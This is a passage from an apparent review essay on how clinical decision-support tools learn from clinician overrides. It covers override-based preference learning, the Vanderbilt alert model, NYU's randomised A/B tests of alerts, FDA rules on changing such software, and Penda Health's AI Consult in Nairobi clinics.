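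Liu and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox", in which training for accuracy makes a model less convincing to doctors. They argue that because the reward ignored the reasoning, nothing protected the reasoning when training changed the model. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. On a five-point scale, the reviewers rated the fine-tuned model's treatment plans 4.21 and the other model's 4.09. They rated the reasoning 4.17 and 4.08, respectively. The adjusted P values were .06 and .07, so neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. The preprint had reported both as significant, at .045 and .048. The journal version used a different test and a stricter correction, and describes the findings as exploratory.

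Both reviewers also co-wrote the study. One preferred the fine-tuned model to the reward-trained one in 77.5% of cases and the other in 54%, which is close to chance for 100 cases. The combined preference is too large to be chance, but much of it comes from one doctor at one hospital. The fine-tuned model was also no safer. The reviewers found unsupported statements in 18.5% of its answers, compared with 15% for the reward-trained model. They judged that 10 of the 67 answers flagged across both models could cause real harm if someone acted on them.

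The study's accuracy scores treat the charted plan as correct, but the reviewers chose that plan least often. The reviewers' ratings also barely depended on whether a model agreed with the chart. The fine-tuned model's plans averaged 4.23 when its dose matched the charted one exactly and 4.19 when it didn't.

Several things could explain this. Many patients could reasonably have more than one plan, and the reviewers may have responded to how complete an answer looked. The treating doctor may also have known something the record left out, such as what the patient could afford, which would make a sensible plan look odd to a reviewer. Neither the accuracy scores nor the ratings measured whether treatment worked, so the study can't show whether the chart or the reviewers were closer to what patients needed.

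### Overrides as a source of preferences

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose learning from decisions that clinicians already make. They argue that a clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has compared two options and picked one. They estimate that someone managing 200 people with chronic illnesses might respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from clinicians' actions, but an override also shows which option the clinician turned down.

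Identical responses can mean different things. In one of their examples, a tool recommends starting a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital stays for the condition by about a quarter. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and agrees. A nurse practitioner who has never started anyone on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. A third clinician accepts the advice without much thought, as they do with 95% of recommendations. A system that only counts responses records two votes for the drug and one against, although only the experienced doctor assessed the advice.

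Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides into five types, each of which should change a different part of the system.

| Type | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, but the chart doesn't show it | The information it holds about patients |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor withholds the drug because the patient's potassium is high | The value it gives the recommendation |
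| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its description of the clinic's rules |
| Capability | The clinician has never started anyone on the drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill, and the help it offers |

Clinicians don't label their overrides in this way, so the system has to guess the type. It would use what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, how colleagues responded to similar advice, and any reason given. It then learns the value R of each action from

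P(clinician prefers a to r) = σ((β₀ + β₁κ) × [R(a) − R(r)]),

where r is the recommendation, a is what the clinician did instead, and κ is the clinician's skill at this kind of decision, from 0 to 1. The constants β₀ and β₁ set how much weight a response gets regardless of skill and how much skill adds. The lower the skill, the closer the formula treats the choice to a coin toss, and the less the system learns from it.

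The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system drops good advice because few of its users know how to follow it. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation for the heart drug because they lack the skill to start the drug, and the 15 experts accept the recommendation. If an expert's response counts as one vote and a less skilled clinician's as 0.3, the acceptances outweigh the overrides by 15 to 10.5, but at 0.8 they are outweighed by 28 to 15. The weighting works only if the system correctly identifies the less skilled clinicians and discounts their responses heavily enough.

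The system would first estimate clinicians' skill from their credentials and experience, then raise the estimate for those whose behaviour the current model predicts well. This is circular, because a doctor who is right when the model is wrong will look unskilled, and one who accepts every recommendation may look like an expert. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the system could settle on a mistake that its users share. They would test each new model on patients whose outcomes are known, and reject it if the actions it rates more highly are associated with worse outcomes.

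Their formula also lets the value of an action depend on its setting, including how the clinic is paid. A clinic that charges for each visit earns money from a referral, whereas one paid for results may lose money if the referral delays treatment. The system therefore learns a mixture of what helps the patient and what benefits the clinic financially. Singh and colleagues argue that it can learn patients' interests only where payment rewards good outcomes. Even there, payment depends on something measurable, such as getting blood pressure below a threshold within a year, and a patient may care more about side effects.

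A system of this kind can also make its own mistakes harder to detect. If it learns to stop recommending referrals to cardiologists, clinicians can no longer accept or reject those recommendations, so it gets no more evidence about whether they were useful. The override rate falls, which looks like progress, while the few patients who needed a cardiologist get worse. Singh and colleagues suggest checking for advice that the system has stopped giving and bringing some of it back from time to time.

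All of this is still a design. It grew out of work on one platform at Altitude, the company where the researchers are based. They say validation is under way but report no results.

### Accepting part of an answer

Clinicians often want to change only part of a recommendation, as half of the intensive-care clinicians who tried the AI Clinician did. Singh and colleagues consider such changes the most informative response. If a tool suggests 10 mg of a drug and an experienced doctor gives 5 mg, the system learns that the drug was right and the dose was too high, and roughly by how much, whereas a rejection would have shown only that something was wrong.

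*Negotiative Alignment* (Doo, Shah and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking clinicians for this detail directly. A radiologist reviewing an AI-written report would accept the useful parts, mark the errors and score each error by severity. Suppose a chest X-ray report correctly describes pneumonia but puts the patient's old rib fracture on the wrong side and misses a collapsed lung. A radiologist who can only accept or reject the whole report must either approve a dangerous omission or discard a correct finding. With graded feedback, the developers can leave the pneumonia finding alone and work first on the missed collapsed lung.

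Singh and colleagues want a clinician's response to take one or two clicks, leaving the software to infer the reason. Doo and colleagues ask the clinician to explain more, which should be more reliable but takes longer. Someone also has to decide how many fractures reported in the wrong location are as bad as one missed collapsed lung, much as the designers of a sepsis reward have to weigh organ damage against death. Doo and colleagues outline a demonstration using chest X-rays and an existing AI model, MedRAX, but have no final results.

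In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, some radiologists asked to be able to mark an output as right or wrong, show where the error was and add a short comment. They especially wanted this for recurring mistakes, such as software misreading a nipple's shadow or the wires of a heart monitor. They wanted giving feedback to be quick and built into their normal reading of scans.

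### When an override is a mistake

Learning from overrides makes sense only if enough of them are right, and the proportion varies widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the proportion judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of this variation reflects the studies' different standards, but a developer still can't assume a typical figure.

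Training a model on clinicians' overrides could help in one setting and cause harm in another. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts for medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found only 28 clinically relevant. A model that learned to withhold most of these alerts would spare doctors many irrelevant ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the primary-care clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. Reviewers considered 68% of them appropriate, but many of the others exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. If a model were trained on those clinicians' responses, almost a third of the overrides it learned from would be inappropriate.

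Weighting by skill doesn't solve the problem of fatigue, because skilled clinicians also get tired. None of the five types in Singh and colleagues' proposal clearly covers an expert who dismisses an alert unread after 40 others that day. The system could easily treat that dismissal as expert judgement and give it full weight. Singh and colleagues also warn that if the experts share a bad habit, giving them more weight will make the model learn it faster.

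A clinician who departs from the advice may not have seen it. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 video visits at a US urgent-care service where software suggested diagnoses and treatments. The doctors' decisions differed from the suggestions in 43% of visits, but doctors had to scroll down to see the suggestions, and nobody recorded whether they did. A system that treated every difference as an override would infer a preference even when the doctor hadn't seen the suggestions.

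Expert reviewers rated the software's plan higher in 21% of visits, the doctor's higher in 11%, and the two equal in the rest. The software was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while the doctors were better at responding to new information during the visit. A model that learned from every disagreement would therefore pick up some useful corrections but more of the doctors' lapses. The balance is uncertain because the reviewers knew which plan came from the software, and employees of K Health, which makes the software, took part in the review.

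### A test at Vanderbilt

In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict whether users at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would accept or override an alert. They used nearly three million alerts from 2019 and 2020, of which staff had accepted 12.3%. The model's AUROC was 0.92. They then used other software to turn the patterns it had learned into proposed rules, such as not showing a given alert in a given department.

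The process produced 1,727 suggestions that met the researchers' statistical criteria, and the researchers classified 96 of them as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes the hospital had already made to its alerts, and clinicians endorsed the other 20 in interviews. One of the matches was to stop warning staff on the postnatal ward about giving certain painkillers in pregnancy, because patients there had already given birth. Together, the 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of all the alerts.

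Other suggestions would have been harmful. One alert prompts staff to assess a patient immediately when a screening test finds signs of suicidal thinking. Users logged in under one psychiatric department rarely accepted it, so the software proposed hiding it from them. The experts rejected this and said these staff might need retraining. The software also proposed hiding a reminder to record children's weights from nurses at a mainly adult hospital, and an expert again thought the staff might need more education. In both cases the model had predicted the users' behaviour well but had no information about whether that behaviour was right, and only the experts' review prevented it from hiding a useful alert.

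### Telling the reasons apart

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking response times, stated reasons and later safety problems as well as the override rate. The table lists what might point to each explanation.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The clinician never saw the advice | The screen log shows that nobody opened or scrolled to it |
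| Better knowledge | A note gives a fact missing from the data, and independent reviewers agree once they know it |
| Haste | Overrides rise when the clinic is running late, and the clinician deals with the problem at a later visit |
| Alert fatigue | The same clinician dismisses the same alert more often, and faster, after many others |
| Habit | The clinician responds in the same way whatever the patient's test results |
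| Lack of skill | The clinician accepts the advice once it comes with instructions |

None of these signs is conclusive. An experienced doctor may recognise a useless alert in a second, so a fast dismissal is not necessarily careless. Stated reasons can be unreliable too. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons Poly and colleagues found, but a busy doctor can select it without meaning to do anything. The hospital can check whether monitoring took place by looking for the follow-up blood test. Free-text comments may be more revealing. The Vanderbilt researchers used a large language model to summarise them in *Why do users override alerts?*

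Comparing clinicians helps to separate the quality of the advice from the habits of the person reading it. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of an AI's suggestions. A model trained only on the third radiologist's responses would learn to treat most of the suggestions as bad. If all three read the same images, and other experts judged a sample of both the accepted and the rejected suggestions, developers could see whether that radiologist was more careful or just harder to please. Experts did something similar for the red alerts of a tool used in Nairobi clinics. The sample must include accepted suggestions because a clinician who agrees with everything leaves no overrides to review.

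Expert review can't catch a mistake that the experts share, so a developer also needs to know what happened to the patients. But as with the AI Clinician's old records, a simple comparison of outcomes can mislead, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. Singh and colleagues call for statistical methods that adjust for such differences. Those methods can adjust only for what is in the data, so they are least reliable when a doctor overrode the advice because of something missing from the record.

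## Randomised tests between versions of an alert, and the rules on changing a tool in use

A hospital can get round this problem by choosing at random which patients or clinicians get which version of an alert. If the groups are large enough, each will have about the same share of sicker patients and more tired doctors, so a difference in results probably comes from the alert. Software companies call this A/B testing and use it to decide, for example, where to put an icon on a web page. Almost no hospitals used it in their operations when NYU Langone Health, a New York health system, began a programme of such tests in 2018.

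*Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes a health system that was showing doctors millions of alerts a year, posting thousands of reminder letters and phoning about 19,000 patients after they left hospital, but "had no real idea" whether any of this worked. In the first year, the team finished ten randomised tests, with running costs below $350,000 a year. The letters, tested on 3,457 patients, did nothing to close gaps in preventive care, and the phone calls, tested on 3,267, did not change readmissions. Changing a few sentences in the script for booking annual check-ups produced more appointments.

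### How a test runs

Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, describe how the programme tested alerts at NYU, where the number of alerts had grown from 13 to 117 in five years. They report on two alerts, both of which followed fixed rules and used no AI. One prompted nurses to order a flu vaccine when they filled in a screening form for an eligible inpatient. The other appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a smoker who had received no counselling in the past three months.

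The team starts by watching and interviewing users for about a week. It then sketches alternatives, tries them in a test copy of the records software, and decides in advance which safety measures to watch. Each test runs for four or five weeks, while the team counts how often the alert appears and how often users accept its suggestion. These figures are available almost immediately. At the end of the round, the team adopts a version, designs another or drops the idea.

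NYU's software could randomise patients but not clinicians, so in the flu test a nurse with several patients might see the old alert for one and the new alert for the next. Whatever the nurse learned from the new wording would also affect how they responded to the old, which tends to hide any difference between the two. For the smoking alert, the team assigned versions to whole practices instead.

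NYU's ethics board classed the programme as quality improvement, so neither patients nor clinicians could opt out. In return, the team tests only low-risk ways of delivering care that doctors already recommend. Horwitz and colleagues say that whether a treatment itself works should be tested in a clinical trial.

### Four versions of a flu alert

| Version | What changed | Alerts per patient per day | Vaccination compliance at discharge |
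|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original alert | 23.6 | 90.8% (versions 1 and 2) |
| 2 | Text told nurses they could order the vaccine without a doctor's signature | 23.1 | |
| 3 | No "dismiss" button; clicking "accept" placed the order | 8.4 | 87.7% |
| 4 | Switched off in units such as post-surgical recovery; new buttons paused the alert | 7.3 | 89.0% |

Nurses had often said in interviews that they thought ordering the vaccine was outside their role. Version 2 addressed this belief but made no detectable difference (p = 0.52). After this result, the team went back to the rules that triggered the alert and found a more basic fault. Nurses who dismissed the alert did not realise that it would return the next time they filed a form. Version 3 removed the option to dismiss it, so nurses had to order the vaccine or give a reason for not doing so, and the number of alerts fell by 64%. The team designed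 version 4 after noticing that nurses in some units dismissed the alert far more often than those in others, and that the timing was often wrong for the patient.

The team compared only versions 1 and 2 in a randomised test. It was so sure of the later changes that it didn't want to leave half the nurses with a worse alert while it tested them. That seems reasonable, since a fall from 23 alerts a day to 8 is too large to put down to the season. But without randomisation, nobody can tell how the later changes affected vaccination. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*, a 2025 paper, reports that the alerts fell without lowering the rate of vaccine orders. Compliance at discharge was slightly lower after the changes, but the rounds covered different parts of different flu seasons, so the changes may not have caused the dip.

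The acceptance rate is even harder to interpret. Users accepted the original alert only 2% of the time, but the rate could not have been much higher, because the alert appeared 23 times a day and stopped after a single order. Even if every patient had got an order on the first day, only about one alert in 23 (4%) would have counted as accepted. Acceptance rose sharply after the redesign, partly because a nurse who clicked "accept" just to clear the screen now ordered a vaccine by doing so. For a recommended vaccine, this probably does little harm. With a sepsis alarm that is wrong seven times out of eight, the same design would raise acceptance by generating orders for needless antibiotics.

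### A finding that did not hold up

For the smoking alert, the team wrote three messages, saying that doctors could bill for counselling, that it was part of good care, or that the institution expected it. Horwitz and colleagues reported that the billing message worked best. They projected that using it everywhere would lead to 1,842 more patients a year getting a prescription to help them stop smoking, and to $373,000 in billings. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, a 2020 paper, cited the finding as an example of what hospitals can learn from such tests.

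Austrian and colleagues later found that the groups of practices had not started out equal.

| Message | Acceptance before the test | Acceptance in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling can be billed | 26% | 27% |
| Counselling is good care | 21% | 21% |
| The institution expects it | 21% | 25% |

The billing message looks best in the last column, but the practices that received it were already ahead before the test began and barely changed during it. The health system had also reorganised some practices partway through, and the statisticians had misread how the software grouped them. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between practices, no message was significantly better in any of three rounds over eight months, and adding pictures did not help. The 2019 claim was about prescriptions, while the later analysis counted any positive action, so the analysis doesn't strictly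 refute the claim, though it removes most of the reason to believe it.

The later result is not good evidence that wording is irrelevant either. If the institutional message gets 25% acceptance, the billing message could plausibly get anything from about 14% to 36%. That range is wide for a round with 26,975 alerts because the trial assigned messages by practice rather than by patient.

### Clicks in a week, deaths in decades

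The number of patients a test needs for each version is, by the standard approximation,

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the outcome under the two versions. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because the difference is squared, small differences need very large tests.

Suppose an alert recommends a very good treatment, one that lowers a patient's risk of dying from 10% to 8%. The alert appears for 6,000 patients a week, roughly the rate in NYU's first smoking round. With the old wording, 21% of patients start the treatment, compared with 24% with the new wording. Half of those who start are still taking it three months later, but the lower risk applies to everyone who starts.

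| Outcome | Old wording | New wording | Patients per version | Time to enrol them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts the alert | 21% | 24% | 3,000 | 1 week |
| Patient still on treatment at three months | 10.5% | 12% | 7,000 | 2 to 3 weeks, then a three-month wait |
| Patient dies | 9.58% | 9.52% | 3.8 million | 24 years |

The dismissal rate is one minus the acceptance rate, so a test that measures it needs the same 3,000 patients. Detecting a difference in deaths takes over a thousand times as many, because the new wording changes the treatment of only three patients in 100, and the treatment saves only one in 50 of those. The drug's own trial would have needed about 3,200 patients in each group, because everyone in one group gets the drug and nobody in the other does.

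These figures assume that the hospital randomises patients. If it randomises practices, visits to the same practice resemble each other, because one doctor may counsel every smoker and another none. Suppose 5% of the variation in acceptance lies between practices. Then 300 visits to one practice give as much information as about 19 independent visits, and the one-week test needs about 160 practices for each version. Running the test for longer barely helps, because an unlimited number of visits to one practice would give only as much information as 20 independent visits.

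Horwitz and colleagues therefore look for projects with many events and short-term outcomes that the hospital already records. This is sensible for a single test, but over many rounds it steers revisions towards changing what staff do on screen within a few weeks. For example, if the billing message had worked, doctors might have documented more counselling without doing more of it, and this would have counted as a success.

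Clicks are a fair stand-in when the recommended action is right for nearly everyone who gets the alert, as with flu vaccine. Predictive models are different because many of their alerts are wrong. In the ward of 1,000 patients from the discussion of net benefit, a sepsis alarm flags 200 patients, 40 of them correctly, and a higher threshold flags 80, 25 of them correctly. If nurses accept exactly the correct alerts, raising the threshold lifts acceptance from 20% to 31%, and the higher threshold would win an A/B test within weeks. But it also misses 15 more patients with sepsis, and acceptance rates don't include patients who are never flagged. To detect these missed cases, the hospital has to count every case of sepsis in both groups, flagged or not.

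The middle row of the table offers a possible compromise, which is to measure whether a patient is still on a treatment, or got antibiotics within an hour of developing sepsis. These outcomes are much closer to what the clinician wants than a click is, and a hospital can still measure them within months. The hospital can also accept less certainty when little is at stake. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Creating a Learning Health System Through Randomization* (2020), a summary of a talk by Horwitz, statistical significance is not always the right threshold for a health system's decisions. If two wordings cost the same and neither can do much harm, the hospital may as well use the one that did slightly better. A revision that changes who gets treated should have a slower trial, and Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi went on to run one after revising their AI tool while it was in use.

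### When an alert is a medical device

NYU could rewrite its flu alert three times in about a year without asking a regulator. A company selling a sepsis alarm may not be so free. In the United States this depends first on whether the software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, interprets a law that exempts software meeting all four of these conditions:

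- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings or continuous glucose readings.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a practice guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional check the basis for the advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

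The FDA lists reminders about immunisations and other preventive care among its examples of exempt software, as long as the clinician can check the basis for them. Both NYU alerts would probably qualify. Software that uses AI can qualify too if the developer explains the method, the data and the validation in plain language. But software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and sounds an alarm is on the FDA's list of devices, whether it uses a model or a simple rule. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to examine the basis for an alarm, and that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act fast.

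The January guidance is looser than the 2022 version it replaced. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had accused the FDA of adding conditions with no basis in the law. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. A developer can therefore move a tool from light to full regulation by changing only how far ahead it predicts.

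### What a developer may change without asking again

A medical device manufacturer must generally go back to the FDA before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than models that their makers want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

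The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts, in which the manufacturer describes each planned change, specifies how it will make and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then release any new version that the plan covers and that passes the tests, but it must tell users what has changed. If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release it. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, with the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the reissued guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

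The 2024 text includes an example close to a sepsis alarm. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Suppose the software catches 90% of cases and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. The manufacturer can release the retrained version without a new submission if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and the tests show that it stays within that limit. The FDA wants each version compared with the original as well as the previous one. Otherwise, five updates that each lost two points could lower the detection rate from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule.

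In the same example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this, since many clinicians want it from an alarm. But the plan did not cover prediction or include a method for testing it, so the new claim needs a new submission.

| Change | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data for the same use | No new submission if the plan specifies it and the new version passes the tests |
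| New alert threshold | Probably the same, if the plan sets limits on missed cases and false alarms |
| New target or reference standard (what counts as a correct answer) | New submission if it departs from the plan |
| New intended use | New submission; a plan cannot cover it |

The entry for thresholds is inferred from the intensive-care example, because moving a threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, as the retraining in that example might. Without a plan, a large threshold change would probably need a new submission because it could significantly affect safety.

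The entry for targets is based on another of the FDA's examples, in which a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the retraining, but the manufacturer has to use a reference standard other than the one it specified, so it needs a new submission. A change like Epic's from billing codes to Sepsis-3 would raise the same issue. The alarm would still be for sepsis, so its intended use would arguably stay the same, but the old test results would no longer show how well it worked. A plan can include Epic's other change, letting each hospital retrain the model on its own patients, if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify a local version.

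For a regulated device, then, the easiest revisions are the ones that improve performance on the existing target. This is reasonable, because the FDA can judge in advance whether fewer false alarms with almost no loss of detection would be an improvement, but it can't judge a target that nobody has chosen yet. But a developer can then release update after update for a poor target, while the revision that would help most has to wait for a new review. A plan can reduce this risk by including outcomes in its tests. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer also checks the retrained model's recommendations against what happened to patients, including adverse events, before releasing it.

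## An AI safety net in Nairobi clinics, from prototype to randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that Kenya's medical device regulator decided AI Consult was outside its remit. The tool uses a large language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Penda Health, which runs the clinics that use it, could therefore revise it more freely than an American device manufacturer could. In January 2025, Penda replaced a version that clinicians had to ask for help with one that checks every visit. It then adjusted when the checks ran, how strict they were and how quickly the answers arrived, and it changed how its clinicians worked.

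In a study that spring, clinicians who had the second version made fewer errors, judging by their records. A randomised trial published in June 2026 also found better records, but could not show that patients did better.

Penda is a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which handle over 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a supervised year as an intern. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool developed.

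### From fixed rules to a button

Penda's first decision support, in 2019 and 2020, used decision trees in the records software, not AI, to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Within a year, and with the help of other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the rules covered few conditions and did little for history-taking or diagnosis.

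Version 1 of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, covered any condition. A clinician clicked a button and chose a type of feedback, and the software sent the visit's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) reported in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Korom and colleagues reported about 60%, perhaps because use kept rising.

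Some clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they used the button only for complex or ambiguous cases. Improving the advice can't help a clinician who is confident but wrong, because that clinician doesn't click to see it. Clinicians also complained that the tool recommended medicines they couldn't get in Kenya and tests that clinics like theirs seldom do.

Early on, Penda's quality team scored the advice in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. None scored lower, and one could not be scored because the notes were too thin. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which a panel of physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, the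 chance of finding none in 99 cases is about one in 3,000, so luck does not explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably had different thresholds for calling advice harmful. The physicians rated 78 of the 115 as minor concerns, and many of the 37 major ones looked like judgement calls when the researchers re-examined them.

Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). The tool's advice removed or reduced a risk in only 118 of the 547 records that started with a safety problem (22%). Part of this gap may reflect inaction rather than a preference for bad advice, because some of the harmful advice endorsed a mistake already in the notes, and a clinician could "adopt" it by changing nothing. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all records, and in 362 cases they kept a risky plan despite helpful advice from the tool.

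### Moving the check into the background

Version 2 runs automatically rather than on request. When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of problems of each severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still keep their original decision.

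NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Penda made many changes before and just after the launch, mostly because clinicians found some part of the tool unworkable. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. If the check ran too early, the model commented on unfinished notes. Penda compromised by running the check when the clinician left a field. At first, a bug meant that closing a red alert about an earlier part of the visit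 counted as leaving the current field, so the software checked half-written notes and often produced another red alert. The engineers fixed this by excluding those clicks.

The model was also too strict in early tests, giving red alerts for many gaps in the patient's history. It was reasonable to want the missing details, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to supply them all, so Penda made the standard more lenient. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Penda was setting alert thresholds, as hospitals do for sepsis alarms, but with instructions and examples instead of a number. Relaxing the standard did not improve history-taking, but it was probably still right because it reduced the risk of alert fatigue.

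The first design had only red pop-ups, which left no way to raise a moderate concern without interrupting the clinician, so Penda added the yellow bell. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming.

Other faults appeared only in live use. Penda staff who shadowed clinicians at every clinic found that the advice arrived late, because the software slowed down when many people used it at once. Penda rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. It valued speed so much that it preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models, which might have handled hard cases better.

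Clinicians also reported alerts that did not suit their clinics. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions warnings that a child's blood pressure was missing, although Penda does not routinely measure it in children. Penda rewrote the prompts to stop the model from flagging the absence of such readings or of tests that the clinics did not offer.

### Changing how clinicians worked

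After the first month, clinicians with version 2 were leaving almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians without it would have. Penda reviewed the alerts, found most of them sound, and concluded that the clinicians' habits had to change as well.

Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left the room, so an alert about a drug could appear when the patient had already collected it from the pharmacy. Penda coached these clinicians to write during the visit and to let the check run before sending the patient on. For some, using the tool this way required a major change to their working day.

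Penda also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and presented real cases in training sessions where a red alert had improved a patient's care. It praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. It sent each clinician with access to the tool a personal score for unresolved red alerts and showed which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Many were surprised by their ranking. Korom and colleagues call this whole effort active deployment.

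### The "left in red" rate

The score was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final check on at least one part of the record was red. A clinician who gets a red alert can leave the record alone or change it, which triggers another check. If the new check is yellow or green and no other part of the record is red, the visit no longer counts toward the rate.

Penda was rewriting the prompts in the first month, and a more lenient prompt produces fewer red alerts whatever the clinicians do, so a fall in the share of visits left in red would not by itself show that clinicians had changed what they did. But AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so new prompts affected both groups' figures and the two could be compared fairly. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. After Penda sped up the tool and began the coaching, the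 rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

Clinicians may start trying to improve the score rather than the care they give. Suppose a child has a cough and a fever, and the model gives a red alert because nothing in the notes justifies the antibiotic. The clinician can withdraw the antibiotic or add a note that the child is breathing fast. The note makes the record more accurate if the clinician had counted the breaths but forgotten to write the number down. Otherwise, it makes the record less accurate, and the child still gets the antibiotic. The "left in red" rate improves equally in all three cases.

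The rate also counts a justified refusal as a failure. One clinician complained that prescribing injections triggered red alerts even after they had noted that the patient was vomiting everything. The clinician at the tenth percentile left 20% of visits in red at the start of the study and none at the end. That may reflect excellent care, but it also means that by then the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates never kept a decision that the model still rated red.

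Korom and colleagues checked whether the colours matched physicians' opinions. The table shows how often physicians who read the records found an error, for each colour of the model's final check.

| Part of the visit | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

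The colours are informative about everything except tests, but they are often wrong, at least by the physicians' standard. More than half of the diagnoses left in red contained no error, while a third of the treatments left in green contained errors. Penda could therefore expect some benefit from lowering the left-in-red rate, but not in proportion to the fall. The link between colour and error could also weaken as clinicians learn what turns a rating green.

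### The 2025 study

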